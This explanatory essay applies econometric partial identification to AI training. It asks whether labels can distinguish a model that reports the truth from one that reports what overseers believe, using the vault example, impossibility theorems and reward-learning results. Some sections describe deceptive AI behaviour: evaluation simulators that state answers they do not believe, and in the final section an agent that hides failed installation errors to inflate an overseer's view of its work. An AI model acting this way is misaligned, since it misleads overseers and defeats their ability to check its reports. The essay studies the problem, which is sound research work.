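# Partial identification of learned objectives: when training data cannot tell "report the truth" from "report what overseers believe"

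## Two rules that agree in training, and what identification means

Partial identification is a branch of econometrics, the statistics of economic data. It studies cases where the data and stated assumptions narrow the possible values of an unknown quantity but don't determine it. The same problem arises when developers train an AI system on answers that people have checked. The system may learn to report what is true or what its checkers would believe. Where the checkers are right, both rules give the same answers, so the training data fit both.

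The *overseer* is the person or process whose judgements supply the training labels (the answers counted as correct) or the rewards. A model follows the *truth rule* if it answers with what is true, as best it can tell. It follows the *belief rule* if it answers with what the overseer would believe after seeing the evidence available to them.

### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem with a story about a vault. A diamond is kept in a building with sensors and with machinery that is too complicated for the owners to operate. They train a *predictor*, a model that takes a camera's pictures so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

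Some actions produce a video that looks good but a bad outcome. The machinery might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a robber has taken it. If the predictor forecasts that misleading video correctly, its internal computation must somehow reflect the tampering, because the tampering causes the video. To get at this information, the developers attach a *reporter*, an additional network component that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly in situations that people cannot follow.

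Two different reporters would pass this training. Christiano and colleagues call them the direct translator and the human simulator. The direct translator follows the truth rule by translating the predictor's internal account of what happened into human terms. The human simulator follows the belief rule by working out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone, and giving that as its answer. If the people never make a mistake in training, both reporters give the same answers on every training case, so both have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the people do make mistakes, training favors the human simulator, which copies the mistakes and so has a lower loss than the direct translator.

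The diamond and vault example is a caricature, as the original report admits, but the same pattern is easy to find in ordinary work. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to label code as correct or faulty from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in the training set is right, the model may have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, and these rules give different labels to code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper calls a model that follows the belief rule an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be human. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the older pair of names to language models.

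Friedl and colleagues also distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the model's own picture of the world, given what it has observed. The truth rule requires honesty in this sense, so a model that follows it can still give false answers where its information is incomplete.

### Four kinds of case

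A simplified vault makes the later steps easy to compute. The question is always whether the diamond is in the vault. The overseer sees only the camera picture and believes it. (In the original story, the overseer also sees the list of actions but cannot follow the complicated ones.) We assume the model can always work out where the diamond is.

| Case | Diamond | Camera | Truth rule | Belief rule | In training? | Share in use |
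|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | present | shows it | yes | yes | yes | 70% |
| B | absent | shows it absent | no | no | yes | 20% |
| C | absent | shows it | no | yes | no | 8% |
| D | present | shows nothing | yes | no | no | 2% |

The rules agree on A and B but give opposite answers on C and D, so in use they differ on 10 cases in every 100. The diamond is missing in 28 cases out of 100, and a model that follows the belief rule reports it as present in 8 of those, more than a quarter. The owners most need a correct answer when the diamond is missing. The overseer would not discover these errors from the pictures, because a C case looks exactly like an A case on the screen.

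Adding C cases to the training set with the overseer's labels would do harm, because the overseer would label each one "yes", which fits the belief rule and contradicts the truth rule. The developers need a *separating case*, which is a case where the two rules give different answers and a correct label is available. Here, that label has to come from someone with a better source than the camera.

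### Supply, demand and the weather

Economists faced the same kind of problem a century ago, when they tried to estimate demand curves from market records. Suppose buyers of a crop want q = 10 − p + u units at price p, and sellers offer q = 2 + p + v, where u and v are unrecorded shifts in demand and supply that average zero. The market settles where the two quantities are equal, which in an average season is at p = 4 and q = 6. An economist has records of prices and quantities from many seasons and wants to find the slope of demand, which is −1.

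Each season contributes one point, where that season's supply and demand curves cross. The points would line up along the demand curve if only supply moved, and along the supply curve if only demand moved, so a reader could mistake one curve for the other. Henry Moore did something like this in 1914, with a "law of demand" for pig iron under which the price rose as output rose. As *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) recounts, the economist Philip Wright replied the next year that Moore's curve was probably closer to a supply curve. Usually both curves move, and the points form a cloud that traces neither.

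A bigger cloud does not help. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagined a prankster who knows the true equations and mixes them. With the numbers above, two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation gives

q = 22/3 − p/3 + (2u + v)/3,

which the prankster presents as demand. Two fifths of demand plus three fifths of supply gives

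q = 26/5 + p/5 + (2u + 3v)/5,

which the prankster presents as supply. Every price and quantity that satisfies the true pair also satisfies the false pair. The false demand curve slopes down and the false supply curve slopes up, as they should. No number of further seasons exposes the fraud, although it has changed the slope of demand from −1 to −1/3. (Koopmans notes a way out. If the economist knew in advance that the shifts in demand and supply were independent of each other, the false shifts would give the prankster away, because both contain u and v.)

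Suppose a wet season brings in 2 more units at every price without changing how much buyers want at each price, so that supply becomes q = 4 + p + v. The average price falls by 1 to 3 and the average quantity rises by 1 to 7, which gives the true demand slope of −1. On the prankster's demand curve, the same fall in price would have raised the quantity by only a third of a unit. The prankster could keep the false curve only by adding rainfall to it, but the economist has already assumed that rainfall does not belong in the demand equation.

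Rainfall here is an *instrument*, a variable that shifts one part of a process and so reveals how another part responds. Using it relies on an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that rainfall shifts supply but not demand. The slope of demand is then the change in quantity associated with rainfall, divided by the associated change in price. Rainfall must also affect the price, because otherwise the calculation divides by zero. As Koopmans points out, if rain does not influence supply, the economist faces the same problem as with the prankster.

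*Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) uses data from the economist Kathryn Graddy, who recorded the prices and quantities of whiting sold by one dealer at New York's Fulton fish market on 111 days between December 1991 and May 1992. Regressing log quantity on log price gives a slope of −0.54, so a price 10% higher goes with a quantity about 5.4% lower. On the 32 days with storms at sea, the average log price was 0.04 and the average log quantity 8.27. On the other 79 days they were −0.29 and 8.63. Log price was therefore 0.33 higher on stormy days and log quantity 0.36 lower, which gives a slope of about −1.1, twice the regression's.

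Whether −1.1 describes demand depends on the exclusion restriction, which requires that storms keep fish off the market without changing how much fish buyers want at a given price. Imbens mentions that traffic near the market could hinder both sellers and buyers, and a storm that blocked the roads would violate the restriction. Wright had seen the same problem in Moore's data. Rain shifts the supply of crops, but it may also shift the demand for pig iron through its effect on general business, so an instrument that works for one good can fail for another. With one instrument and one slope to estimate, the records of price, quantity and weather fit the model whether or not the restriction holds, so the case for it has to come from knowledge of the trade.

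### The same terms in the vault

In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of more than two dozen uses of the word *identification*, Lewbel (2018) defines a quantity as identified if everything that unlimited data of a given kind could reveal, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if they imply the same distribution of the observable data. The prankster's pair of curves and the true pair are equivalent when the records contain only price and quantity, but not when the records also include rainfall and the economist assumes that rainfall doesn't shift the demand curve.

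The phrase "of a given kind" matters because collecting more data of the same kind may not help. In Lewbel's example, an experimenter chooses a temperature and records an outcome. However often the experimenter repeats this, the data reveal outcomes only at temperatures the laboratory can reach. The vault's training set is limited in the same way. Its labels cover A and B, so the truth rule and the belief rule are observationally equivalent in it, and they would remain so with a million times as many examples of the same kind. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies observational equivalence to the testing of AI systems, where different hypotheses about a model's alignment can predict identical behaviour under an evaluation but different behaviour outside it.

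The vault differs from a market in what is unknown. In a market, the economist wants to recover the true demand curve that helped produce the records. In the vault, we know that the overseer produced the labels by looking at the camera, but we don't know which rule the trained model will follow. A rule is compatible with the data if it reproduces the labels. Treating only compatible rules as candidates assumes that training ends with a model that fits its labels.

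The *identified set* is the set of all values of the unknown that are compatible with the data and the assumptions. In the vault one can simply list it. A rule that depends only on the kind of case assigns yes or no to each of four kinds, so there are sixteen such rules. The labels require yes on A and no on B. That excludes twelve of the sixteen, among them "always say yes", and leaves four:

- the truth rule (no on C, yes on D)
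- the belief rule (yes on C, no on D)
- a rule that gives yes if the diamond is there or the camera shows it (yes on both)
- a rule that gives yes only if the diamond is there and the camera shows it (no on both)

This is *partial identification*, which means that the data have excluded some candidates but left more than one. If the analyst assumes that the model follows either the truth rule or the belief rule, the set shrinks to two. The labels don't support that assumption, so the analyst needs some other reason for making it. Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, call the smallest set that the data and assumptions justify the sharp identified set. Because that set can be hard to derive, they also accept a larger one that is certain to contain the true value. An analyst who used only the A labels would be left with a set of eight rules, which is correct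 but larger than necessary.

Training data can determine some of a model's answers without determining which rule it learned. All four surviving rules agree on cases A and B. If the model treats those cases in use as it did in training, its answers are determined for 90% of uses and undetermined for the other 10%. The economist Charles Manski's method of bounds turns this kind of gap into limits on how often the model will be wrong.

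An equivalent of the rain would have to change what the overseer believes about the diamond without moving the diamond. Suppose a technician removes the diamond and then plays an old recording through the camera. That produces a C case, and the technician knows the right label. When the recording starts, the reporter's answer changes under the belief rule but not under the truth rule. The exclusion restriction can fail here too, for instance if the technician plays the recording only on days when the diamond is out for cleaning and never tells the person who writes the labels. Christiano and colleagues examined several ways of getting labels from people who know more than the camera shows, and found a way for each to fail.

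### Identification and estimation

*Estimation* concerns what can be learned from a finite sample, which is a separate question from identification. Koopmans separated the two by supposing that the analyst knows the exact distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply, and asking what would still be uncertain. In the fish market, if the exclusion restriction holds, data from unlimited days of trading would determine the slope of demand. Graddy had 111 days. If the days are treated as independent, the spreads that Imbens reports imply a standard error of about 0.15 for the gap of 0.36 in log quantity, so the estimate of −1.1 is rough. More days would make it more precise, but they would not help an economist who had only prices and quantities to identify the slope.

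In the vault example, a developer with ten thousand A and B cases has almost no estimation problem, but has an identification problem that another ten thousand such cases would not reduce. Now suppose the technician labels C cases and gets one in ten wrong at random. A single label leaves some doubt about which of the two rules fits better, and a few hundred leave practically none. This doubt is an estimation problem, because collecting more of the same labels removes it.

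### From single answers to sets

For a long time, econometricians treated identification as a yes-or-no question and looked for assumptions strong enough to get a yes. Koopmans and Reiersol warned against this in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (1950). They held that a model should rest on prior knowledge and perhaps simplicity, and that "scientific honesty" rules out choosing one because it makes the interesting quantity identifiable. Some early work did report sets of possible values. *Partial Identification in Econometrics* (Tamer, 2010) traces the practice to Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 derived upper and lower bounds on a regression slope when both variables contain measurement error. Tamer remarks that such results had almost no influence on applied work before the 1990s.

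The change came with a programme that Manski began in 1989. As Molinari (2019) describes it in *Econometrics with Partial Identification*, the analyst first asks what the data reveal with hardly any assumptions, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports what each contributes. This may produce a single answer, but that is not the aim. The approach is now well established in economics, but Manski (2026) reports in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that many researchers still hold to exact estimates and predictions, even where these rest on fragile foundations.

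## Checking whether the training data can separate the rules

An identification analysis starts on paper, before anyone trains a model. In Basse and Bojinov's (2020) *A general theory of identification*, the analyst lists every state of affairs that the assumptions allow and works out, for each one, what the data would look like and what the answer to the question would be. The identified set is the set of answers from the states that would have produced the actual data.

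For the vault, the analyst would write down:

- the unknown: what the trained model will answer on C and D
- the data: the overseer's labels, which are yes on A and no on B
- the assumptions: the model's answer depends only on the kind of case, and the model reproduces its training labels
- the candidates: the sixteen yes/no rules

The assumptions should also include where the labels come from, because Lewbel treats how people collect and measure data as part of a model.

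Four of the sixteen rules fit the training data because nothing in it fixes the answers on C and D, and each unfixed answer doubles the number of rules that fit. With k kinds of case and labels on m of them, 2^(k−m) rules fit. For a vault with twenty kinds of case and labels on fifteen, thirty-two rules would fit.

The same count shows in advance how much new labels would help. In the table, only the "either" rule gives yes on both C and D, and only the "both" rule gives no on both.

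| Labels in the training set | Rules that fit |
|---|---|
| A and B | truth, belief, either, both |
| A and B, plus C as the overseer sees it (yes) | belief, either |
| A and B, plus C labelled correctly (no) | truth, both |
| All four, as the overseer sees them | belief |
| All four, labelled correctly | truth |

Correct labels on C exclude the belief rule but not the "both" rule, under which the model reports a theft whenever the camera fails. An analyst who considered only the truth and belief rules would wrongly conclude that these labels leave only the truth rule.

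Whether a test identifies the model's rule can also depend on the result. Suppose an auditor has narrowed the candidates to the truth rule, the belief rule and "always say yes", and asks a trained model about A and B. If the model answers yes to both, it must be following "always say yes", but if it answers yes to A and no to B, the truth rule and the belief rule both remain. Basse and Bojinov therefore distinguish identification at the data actually observed from identification everywhere, which holds whatever the data turn out to be.

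### The right labels and the learned rule

Whether the data determine the right answers on unlabelled cases is a separate question from which rule a network will adopt after training on the labels, though the two are easily confused.

The question about right answers is a missing-data problem. Basse and Bojinov ask the general version, which is whether the recorded outcomes determine the distribution of the unrecorded ones. They don't without an assumption that links the two. In the vault, the camera was right in every A and B case. We would see this whether the camera is always right or a good robber can fool it, and a technician can find out which by opening the door.

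Even if the technician knows the right label for every C case, four rules still fit the training set if those labels are left out of it. Conversely, a network might learn the truth rule from A and B alone, while its developers cannot check because they cannot work out the right answers on C. Which rule it learns depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the training algorithm as well as on the labels. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that a network would learn to translate, because the predictor already understands the situation. But they did not think it obvious which of the two reporters gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, would find. Counting the rules that fit the labels cannot show which one a network will learn, and experiments on trained networks give more direct evidence.

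Friedl and colleagues draw a related contrast with the economics of incentives. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. They have this incentive when they bid because the auctioneer will hand the object to the winner. A model in use gets no reward for a correct answer about a C case. Its answer depends on what it learned in training, so developers have to shape what it learns then.

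### What the overseer and the model can see

Friedl and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to prove results about this. Such a diagram has a circle for each feature of the environment, a square for each decision and a diamond for the reward. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker sees that variable before choosing. A variable is *latent* for a party that does not see it. Their running example is a weather reporter that uses a station's readings of temperature, rainfall and wind to answer questions. Sunshine is latent for both the reporter and the developers, but the reporter may be able to infer it because it affects the readings.

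In a diagram of the vault, arrows run from the robber's actions to the diamond and to the camera picture. The model has access to the picture and to the traces of tampering in the predictor's computation, while the overseer sees only the picture. The reward depends on the model's answer and the overseer's verdict. No arrow runs directly from the diamond to the reward, and the developers cannot add one because they cannot base a reward on something they do not observe.

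The diagrams can also represent a *distribution shift*, which replaces the probabilities of some variables and leaves the other causal links unchanged. For example, the weather reporter might start to receive readings from a country where the average temperature is 20°C instead of 10°C. In the vault, the arrival of more skilled robbers would also be a shift, and it would raise the share of C cases. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from every possible shift to a policy, which determines how the agent answers each input. The agent is *robustly capable* if its policy earns the highest available expected reward under every shift. Suppose the station's wind gauge jams at "no wind" and the developers check answers against a second station. A robustly capable reporter that learns of the fault will stop repeating the gauge's reading and infer the wind from the other measurements.

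### When honest answers are also true

Developers would like to reward honesty, meaning that the model reports its own best guess, but they usually cannot because they do not have access to that guess. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers lack insight into what a model assesses to be true. *Truthful AI* (2021) says that an AI system might change its beliefs whenever it wanted to state a falsehood, which would make the statement honest.

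The natural substitute is to reward true answers, and Friedl and colleagues illustrate a good argument for it with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. If an infallible video review checks every decision afterwards and the referee is rewarded for each correct one, the referee does best by making the call that seems most likely to be right. Rewarding truth therefore encourages honesty, even though some honest calls will be wrong.

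A referee's calls can be wrong for two reasons. The first is imperfect information. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, a referee who trusts them will pass on their occasional mistakes, and nobody in that position could do better. The second is a mistaken belief. A referee with perfect linesmen may overrule a correct report because the referee thinks they have taken bribes.

Theorem 4.1 of the paper covers the case where both causes of error are absent. If an agent's observations are enough to determine the right answer, then above some level of capability its best guesses are always correct, so the honest policies and the truthful policies are the same.

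The proof depends on a result by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. An agent's *regret* is the expected reward it loses compared with the best policy. They show that if the regret stays small under a wide range of shifts, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret. When the observations determine the right answer, the true model gives that answer a probability of 1, so the agent's model gives it at least 1 − cδ, where δ is the regret and c is a constant that depends on the environment. The right answer is therefore the agent's best guess whenever cδ is below one half. With c = 10, for example, this holds for any regret below 0.05.

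Richens and Everitt reconstruct the causal model by mixing shifts in different proportions and finding the mixture at which the best decision changes. In the vault example, suppose the model has to say whether the diamond is present before it sees any picture, and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With probability p the day is ordinary, and with probability 1 − p the vault is visibly empty. The diamond is present in A and D, which make up 72% of ordinary cases, so "yes" is right with probability 0.72p. The model should switch from "no" to "yes" when p passes 0.5/0.72, about 0.69. An observer who finds the switch at that point can calculate the 72% from it.

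This calculation requires the observer to know what the model is rewarded for. Richens and Everitt assume the observer knows this, but here it is in doubt. Suppose the model is rewarded for matching the overseer, who believes the diamond is present in A and C, which make up 78% of ordinary cases. The switch comes at 0.5/0.78, or about 0.64. An observer who thought the reward was for truth would conclude that the model puts the chance of the diamond being there at 78%, so the same choice fits two combinations of goal and belief.

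Theorem 4.1 also depends on their other conditions. The best policy must change under at least some shifts. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its reward. This holds for a reporter that comments on a finished recording, but fails if guards act on its answers and change what happens to the diamond. The result covers only "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as those where one variable changes the spread of another but never its average, so the agent's choices do not reveal the effect.

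The theorem equates two policies for a very capable agent but does not imply that the agent will follow either. A model that follows the belief rule may still represent the diamond's exact location. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy across a range of language models. The larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many of the leading ones lied when pressured to. Lying under pressure is a different fault from following the belief rule, but the result is a reason not to treat high accuracy as evidence of honesty.

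### When the overseer errs in training

The overseer's labels on C cases favor the belief rule, but not every labeling error does. If the overseer presses the wrong button in a random 1% of A cases, "yes" is still the best answer to every A case, and neither rule can predict the slips. Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistakes *learnable* if, given what the model sees, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. On a yes/no question, the most probable verdict is the one with a probability above one half, so if the overseer caught 60% of C cases in a way the model could not predict, "no" would still be the best answer. But if the overseer catches every C case by day and misses every one at night, and the model can see the time, the mistakes at night are learnable even if most verdicts on C cases are right.

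By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluation. The agent gets a reward of 1 for matching the evaluator's verdict, so its best answer is the most probable verdict. In the cases with learnable mistakes, that verdict differs from the answer most likely to be true. A capable agent has an accurate model of the world, so in these cases it gives an answer it does not believe.

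In the four-case vault with "yes" labels on C, the either rule fits the labels as well as the belief rule does, and it gives the correct answer on D. A model that fits these labels must answer falsely on C, but it has to follow the belief rule on D only if it would also earn the highest training reward there, even though it wasn't trained on D. Calling the model dishonest also requires assuming that it performs well beyond its training data, because Richens and Everitt's result requires good performance under far more shifts than a training set usually contains. A less capable model might give the false answer on C because it believes that answer.

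Christiano and colleagues argue that if training favored the truth rule when the labels were perfect, it would still do so with some small number of errors. If 10,000 examples were enough to teach the truth rule, developers could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Developers could also penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better, or find the few labels with the most influence on disputed cases and check them again. Theorem 5.1 doesn't allow for any such tolerance, because a robustly capable agent by definition gives up no reward. A real training process may well produce a simpler rule that is slightly less accurate, though the truth rule may not be the simpler one.

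### When the overseer errs only outside training

When only A and B are labeled, the overseer has made no mistakes, so the goals of matching the diamond and matching the overseer's verdict would explain the rewards equally well. Friedl and colleagues call this *goal-environment ambiguity*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, under every training distribution, the same policies are optimal for both. The goals are then observationally equivalent, with optimal behavior as the data. They need not give equal rewards, since a goal that gives a reward of 5 for each correct answer has the same optimal policies as one that gives 1.

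The ambiguity does harm only if the goals diverge somewhere else. The paper's definition requires at least one distribution on which every policy that is optimal for one goal does very badly on the other. In ordinary use, a model that follows the belief rule is right in 90 cases out of 100, which some people would not consider very bad. On a distribution made up entirely of C cases, it would never be right. One such distribution is enough to satisfy the definition, however rarely it occurs.

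Lemma 1 combines these conditions. Suppose a training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions, and the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one. Then the strategy may output an agent that *goal misgeneralises*, meaning it remains capable under new conditions but pursues the wrong goal there. The proof uses an agent that pursues the divergent goal perfectly everywhere. Its behavior in training is also optimal for the intended goal because of the ambiguity, so the strategy may output it. It does very badly on the intended goal somewhere outside training because the two goals diverge.

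Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to overseers. It covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some on another. Rewarding the most probable truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator then have the same optimal policies throughout training, but different ones where the evaluator is wrong. So a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

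The paper's appendix explains "may output" as meaning "for all the developers know". The phrase describes a possibility that the developers cannot rule out, without specifying how likely it is. The theorem would hold if the belief rule emerged in nine training runs out of ten, or in one out of a million, as long as the developers had no grounds to exclude it. The same reasoning shows that training may produce an honest agent. The "impossibility" in the paper's title therefore means that an honest agent cannot be guaranteed. Evidence about what networks tend to learn could help estimate the risk, but the theorem doesn't provide any.

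The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that training is indifferent, meaning that a strategy may output any agent that fits the training data. Given that assumption, the theorem follows if an agent that follows the belief rule fits the data, which it does whenever the overseer is right throughout training. Someone who wants to avoid the theorem's conclusion therefore has to argue that training is not indifferent, for instance because the algorithm prefers one kind of rule.

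The theorem also applies to training that depends only on behavior. Two models that give the same answers receive the same reward, whatever happens inside them. The theorem does not rule out methods that treat the two models differently based on their internal computation.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of those variables. Real systems may not meet this condition. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that tracks what occupies each point in space, while people think in terms of "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". Without shared variables, even defining an honest answer is harder. But the labels on A and B would not separate the rules any better, so the negative result does not depend on this assumption, although Theorem 4.1 does.

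In the vault example, we took the model's knowledge as given and left its goal open. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict its behaviour either. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and tries to make as many patients healthy as possible. It has learned the exact success rates of the treatments, which are 60% for the first and 40% for the second. Then the patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit all the earlier records equally well, but under one the success rates become 80% and 20%, and under the other they become 40% and 80%. An observer who does not know which causal model the AI has learned cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

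Bellot and colleagues find that past behavior permits no inference about the AI's choices in new conditions if the AI may also have a goal unrelated to the observed one. The observer can again infer some limits on those choices if they can assume that the two goals are correlated, but they need grounds other than the behavior for that assumption.

### When correct labels cover the overseer's mistakes

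A model that follows the belief rule loses reward in training when C cases have correct labels. Christiano and colleagues consider a way to get such labels without a technician in the vault. A trusted person operates the machinery, tries to fool a colleague who watches the camera, and writes the label. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. The observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them and believes the picture. The operator's label is "no", so a reporter that simulates the observer gets the case wrong.

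A more thorough simulator would work out what a person would conclude after checking for all hundred weaknesses, so it would detect number 9. It would match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. It would fail when the tampering exploits a physical effect that no person understands, because then even the most careful person would find nothing wrong.

This reporter has no row in the four-case table because the table treats all C cases alike. Splitting them into C1, tampering that a careful person could understand, and C2, tampering that no person could, gives five kinds of case and thirty-two rules. Correct labels on A, B, C1 and D leave two rules, the truth rule and a belief rule for an overseer who has thought of everything a person can. These differ only on C2. The table's result that correct labels on C and D leave only the truth rule therefore holds only if the labelled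 C cases include some from C2, and the operator cannot produce labelled C2 cases.

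## Working out which objectives fit an overseer's feedback

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's behavior, infer an objective from them, and train the model to pursue it. The unknown here is the objective the overseer has in mind. Whether the trained model adopts it is a separate question. There are infinitely many possible objectives, so an analyst cannot list them as we listed the sixteen rules for the vault, but can describe the whole identified set with a little algebra.

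A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of states and the steps between them. A *reward function* R gives each step a number, and the *return function* G adds these numbers up over a trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy, or way of choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected return.

### When the overseer sees everything

Suppose an overseer watches two complete trajectories and picks the better one. People make mistakes at this, and more of them when the two are close in value. The usual model, called Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability of preferring the first as

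σ(β(G₁ − G₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and β is a positive number that measures how reliably the overseer picks the better one. With β = 1, a trajectory that is better by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one that is better by 2 wins 88%.

Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so an analyst with unlimited comparisons can calculate the differences from the probabilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses this to show that the comparisons determine the return function up to an additive constant. The constant shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it never changes which policy is best. If the analyst does not know β, the scale of the returns is also undetermined, but that does not affect the best policy either.

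The overseer's mistakes reveal how far apart the returns of different outcomes are, provided the mistakes follow the assumed formula. Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of error would not reveal this. An overseer who always picked the better trajectory would reveal only a ranking. Returns of 0, 1 and 10 give the same ranking as returns of 0, 9 and 10, but an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes, worth 5 in both cases, is better than the middle outcome only in the first case.

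Knowing the return function does not determine the reward function. Suppose an agent walks from a door through a corridor to the vault. If we add 5 to the reward for entering the corridor and subtract 5 from the reward for leaving it, the total for the walk stays the same (ignoring discounting). This is an example of *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero where trajectories end. In a trajectory's return, these terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. If Φ is the same at every starting state, all returns shift by the same constant, so comparisons between them don't change.

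### Learning from demonstrations

Developers can also infer an objective by watching an expert act, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists have long used a similar method, *dynamic discrete choice*, to study workers choosing jobs or managers replacing machinery. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard versions of the two models are equivalent. In the economists' version, the expert always takes the best action, but the value of each action includes a random shock that the analyst does not see. In the machine-learning version, the expert chooses partly at random because the objective includes a bonus for varied behavior. When the shock and the bonus are scaled to match, both versions predict the same probability for every choice, so no record of behavior can show which explanation is correct.

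In both versions, we can calculate from the choice probabilities how much better one action is than another in the same state. Suppose a guard decides every hour whether to wait or to inspect the vault, neither action affects what happens later, and the guard inspects 80% of the time. The reward for inspecting is then higher than the reward for waiting by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. But rewards of 1.39 for inspecting and 0 for waiting fit the record just as well as rewards of 101.39 and 100.

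With many states, each state has one free number of this kind, Φ(s). An analyst can add Φ(s) to the long-run value of every action in state s without changing the expert's choices, as long as the reward changes by Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)], where E[Φ(s′)] is the average of Φ over the states that might come next. This is potential shaping again, with the sign of Φ reversed. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that two reward functions produce the same choices only if they differ by such a term.

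According to Kang, they address this by assuming the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In economist John Rust's well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the analyst takes the replacement cost as given. The choice probabilities then determine all the other rewards. For the guard, setting the reward for waiting to 0 gives a reward of 1.39 for inspecting.

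### Which ambiguity is harmless

An analyst who only wants the best policy does not need an anchor, because shaping never changes which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues generalize this into a test, under which ambiguity is harmless for a purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer. The data can therefore identify a single best policy even when infinitely many reward functions fit.

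They also describe exactly which changes to a reward function pass this test when the purpose is to find the best policies. It must be possible to assign each state a new long-run value that all the previously best actions achieve and every other action falls short of. Shaping meets this condition, and so does multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

Ambiguity about the reward that is harmless in one environment can cause harm in another. Suppose opening a door sets off an alarm half the time. A reward of 1 whether or not the alarm sounds has the same average as a reward of −8 with the alarm and 10 without it, so an expert would make the same choices under both. If a new alarm goes off 90% of the time, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages −6.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that for data of this kind, the expected reward of actions whose consequences have changed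 can take any value.

### When the overseer sees only part

The results on comparisons assume that the overseer sees the whole trajectory. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an overseer who sees only part of it. This overseer forms a belief about which trajectory took place and compares the expected returns under that belief.

When the overseer sees only part of what happened, a training method that assumes they saw everything treats their preferences as judgments of what happened, rather than of what they thought happened. If a given trajectory always produces the same observation, the method learns the belief rule as an objective, valuing each trajectory at the return the overseer believes it has.

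In the main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and may go on to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. The agent can suppress error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log the overseer reads. The overseer values the driver at 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, a failed one subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1. If only the driver appears in the log, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failed installation.

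Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an overseer who sees the short log puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. The overseer would then value that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

| Action after installing the driver | True expected return | Expected return in the overseer's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
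| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Standard training would lead the agent to hide errors at any level of suspicion below 5/6, the point at which the short log looks as bad as a visible failure. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Compared with the best policy, the agent makes the overseer overestimate its work by more on average, and its work looks better as a result.

Even a more suspicious overseer can reward the wrong behavior. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1. But an overseer who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure would value that log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging has a true value of −2.5, and the overseer also values it at −2.5, so standard training favors it. The agent then attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is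 not hiding anything. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent does worse so that the overseer underestimates its work less.

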